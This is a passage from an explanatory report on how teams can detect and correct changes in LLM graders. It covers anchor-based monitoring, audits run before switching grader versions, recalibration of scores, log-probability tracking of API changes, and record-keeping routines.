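A longer window delays the verdict against the system, but the limit on false anchor alarms still holds.

If the agent and the grader both get worse, the intended verdict is still "grader", because a changed grader makes the scores of new outputs unreliable. A team that gets this verdict should not assume the agent is fine. It has to remeasure the grader's error rates before it can correct the agent's score.

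### Results, costs and limits

Li tested the method on 1,498 answers from AI assistants and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 outputs, and any change started at output 300. Li used an α of 0.1, a set of 200 anchors, and a guard window of 300 outputs for the stricter prompt.

| Test | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New grader version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
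| Stricter prompt blamed on the grader | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms with no change, Li's test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with no change, rolling test | 75% | 67% |

The change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by up to 0.07. Li also reports a 97% detection rate for the answers, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change, so they were false. Detection took a median of 498 outputs, or about 100 anchors.

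The version change was an easy test of attribution because it made the grader more lenient, and the second monitor detects only falling scores. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores on four of the five criteria for answers, by 0.04 to 0.15. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the rule attributed the drop to the grader in 91 of 120 runs, compared with 110 with a window of 300.

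In half of those 120 runs, the system had also become worse, and Li counts "grader" as the correct verdict in those runs too. The 110 successes therefore show that the rule recognises a changed grader, but they don't show that it can also detect a worse system when both change at once.

Li also tried an older change detector, the Page–Hinkley test, tuned to keep false alarms rare. It detected the new version in only 8% of the streams of answers and 40% of the streams of summaries.

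The arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the main grader score every new output. The cheap model accounts for about 12.5 percentage points of this, the sampled outputs for 30 and the anchors for 20. A version that cost 21% missed most of the system's declines.

Using too few anchors and regrading them too rarely can be worse than having no attribution rule. With only 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 outputs, the test detected the new version in 4 of 60 runs. In another experiment with the same small set, the score alarm came long before the anchor alarm, and the rule wrongly attributed 48 of 60 grader changes to the system.

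Li replayed saved scores, so an unchanged grader always gave an anchor the same score. A real model grader's scores for the same anchor vary between runs. This noise delays detection and makes the baseline uncertain. An error in the baseline looks like a small permanent change in the grader, so a sensitive test will eventually raise a false alarm. Grading every anchor several times at the start makes this less likely.

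The test also pools all the anchors, so it may miss a change that affects only one topic. Separate tests for three topics would be slower. In the worked example, the threshold would rise from 40 to 120, and even a change affecting every topic would take about 153 anchors to detect instead of 39.

If the shop changes its rubric, employees also have to label the anchors again.

### What an average gap can miss

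Li's test detects only a change in the average gap. Here are four anchors, scored from 1 to 10 by an old grader and two possible replacements.

| Anchor | Human label | Old grader | Replacement that changes the order | Replacement that stops discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The average gap is zero for all three graders, so the running products don't tend to grow with either replacement. But with a pass mark of 6, the old grader passes C and D, the first replacement passes A and C, and the second passes everything.

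This nearly happened with Gemma, whose changes on weak and strong proposals almost cancelled out. Even when the average moves, as it did for Mistral, an alarm doesn't show whether adjusting the scores would fix the problem.

### An audit before switching graders

Zhang and Yang propose that a team run an audit of about 200 model calls before adopting a new version. Both versions grade the same anchors more than once. For example, grading 48 anchors twice with each version takes 192 calls. The team then asks three questions in order.

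| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| *Resolution*: can the new scores still tell outputs apart? | More than half of the scores are identical, or the separation between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 | Withhold the new version |
| *Order*: does the new version rank outputs differently? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's repeated rankings do | Regrade the old outputs, or keep the old version |
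| *Scale*: have the scores only moved up or down? | More than 10% of anchors change sides at the pass mark | Recalibrate the old scores |

The sequence matters because each problem rules out the remedies below it.

Suppose the shop runs the audit on a new version of its grader. The most common score makes up 30% of the new version's scores and its separation is 2.1, so it can still distinguish between replies. The old and new versions' rankings agree with each other about as well as each version's rankings agree across repeated runs. But 7 of the 48 anchors (15%) switch between pass and fail. The shop can adopt the new version and use the anchors to convert old scores to the new scale.

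Answering the first question requires both warning signs. Mistral's new version had a separation of 0.24, just below the limit, but when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, separation fell below the limit in only 51% of the samples. The share of identical scores was a much clearer sign, at 93% on the wider pool of proposals. For graders without this problem, 16 to 24 well-chosen anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94% of the time.

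Zhang and Yang then applied their limits to two pairs of commercial models, using 288 calls for each. They found no collapse in either pair, but recommended recalibration for both because 12.5% of anchors changed sides between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 16.7% changed sides between two DeepSeek models.

Those tests used the first and third questions but skipped the second. Zhang and Yang's figures for the GPT models suggest that the second would have led to a different action. They compare rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On the anchors, tau was 0.85 between the two versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between each version's first and repeat grades. The audit's rule in that case is to regrade.

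The gap on the anchors is small and might be chance. Even if two versions were identical, the agreement between them would be the lowest of the three figures about a third of the time, so the rule needs a margin for error. But on 220 other proposals, tau was 0.66 between the versions and 0.82 when GPT-5.5 graded twice, which suggests a real change in ranking. After recalibration, the versions still gave different verdicts on 19% of those proposals, down from 33%.

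Zhang and Yang warn that anchors can overstate a shift, as they did for Gemma. The anchors understated the shift for GPT-5.5, which was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the wider pool. Anchors help diagnose the type of change, but a team should estimate its size by grading a random sample of real outputs with both versions of the grader.

The audit's limits are conventions that Zhang and Yang formalised after seeing much of their data. They advise checking results close to a limit, such as the 12.5%, on more outputs.

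### What recalibration can repair

On Sunkavalli's essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a school that switched versions would see an apparent decline in its students' writing. Calibrating each version against 100 essays with human scores removed almost all of the decline on average, though any one calibration was typically off by about 7 points.

Scores for individual essays improved much less. Subtracting each grader's average bias reduced the typical error across the 12 graders from 191 points to 160. For Amazon's Nova Lite, with a pass mark of 600, this correction cut false fails from 56% of all essays to 10%. But it raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong.

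A more flexible adjustment can do harm. Matching the whole distribution of scores gave a typical error of 178 points, a larger error than subtracting a single number did, because 100 essays were too few to fit the adjustment well.

### A cheap warning of unannounced changes

A team can run the audit before a planned switch, but a provider may change a model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for such changes that costs almost nothing. It sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token, along with the *log probabilities*, which show how much probability the model assigned to each of the top candidates for that token. These values vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over many requests.

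Running the test every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. The test was also better at detecting small changes that the researchers had made to open models.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a particular change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

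The test works only if the provider reveals log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, 23% of the reachable services did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also looks for a cheap test that an ordinary customer can run.

New server software could also change the response to "x", so a changed response doesn't prove that the model grades differently. The test also can't detect an edit to the shop's grading prompt, because it never uses that prompt. The shop should treat a warning as a reason to regrade its anchors.

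### A routine for a small team

With every set of scores, the shop should save the grader model's exact version, the full prompt, the settings and the version of any source document. Sunkavalli recommends using a dated model version where the provider offers one, because a general name can later point to a different model.

The shop should also save the grader's raw replies, whether the program could read each one, and what it did when it couldn't. Yang and colleagues include these in their minimum record because they couldn't explain a large change in their own results without them. Zhu keeps the original outputs, grader versions, processed records and summary tables linked so that someone can trace a reported result back to the original outputs.

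Instead of running Li's continuous test, a small shop can regrade its 80 anchors once a month and compare each new score with the old score for the same reply. It can keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5% by requiring significance at the 0.4% level (0.05 / 12) in each of the 12 checks. It should also look at the spread and order of the scores, because this test covers only the average.

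**The old and new graders should overlap at every change.** Both should grade the anchors and a random sample of recent outputs before the old one becomes unavailable. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from the account partway through, and the model could not grade any of the 12 essays in the next routine check. Saved scores would still allow a comparison on the anchors, but the old version could no longer grade new outputs.

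tianpan.co's *LLM-as-Judge Drift* (2026) recommends comparing the versions separately for each category of output. The shop might find that they agree on refund requests but not on delivery complaints. It could then continue its record of refund scores and start a new one for delivery complaints.

tianpan.co's *The LLM Judge Is a Versioned Dependency, Not Neutral Infrastructure* (2026) adds a log entry with the date, both versions and the difference on the anchors, and a vertical line on the chart of scores. The line warns readers not to compare results on either side of it without an adjustment.

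**Give the other graders equivalent checks.**

| Grader | When to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code check | After any change to the rule, a software library or the test environment | Rerun it on saved outputs with known verdicts |
| Source comparison | After any edit to the source or the search method | Regrade the anchors with the old source, then with the new one |
| Human review | When reviewers join or leave, and during long projects | Have old and new reviewers grade the same replies without seeing each other's verdicts |

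A single changed verdict from a code check is enough to show that something has changed, provided rerunning the check in a fresh environment gives the same result.

With source comparison, regrading with the old policy shows whether the grader has drifted, and regrading with the new policy shows the effect of the edit. The employees also need to update any labels that the edit has made wrong.

Human reviewers need checks even when the rubric stays the same. tianpan.co's *The Eval Rubric Pulled By Two Drift Vectors* (2026) points out that a written rubric doesn't capture all the assumptions of the people who use it, so a new group of reviewers can suddenly change the standard. Reviewers, unlike models, may also remember an anchor from an earlier check, so each check should use different old replies.
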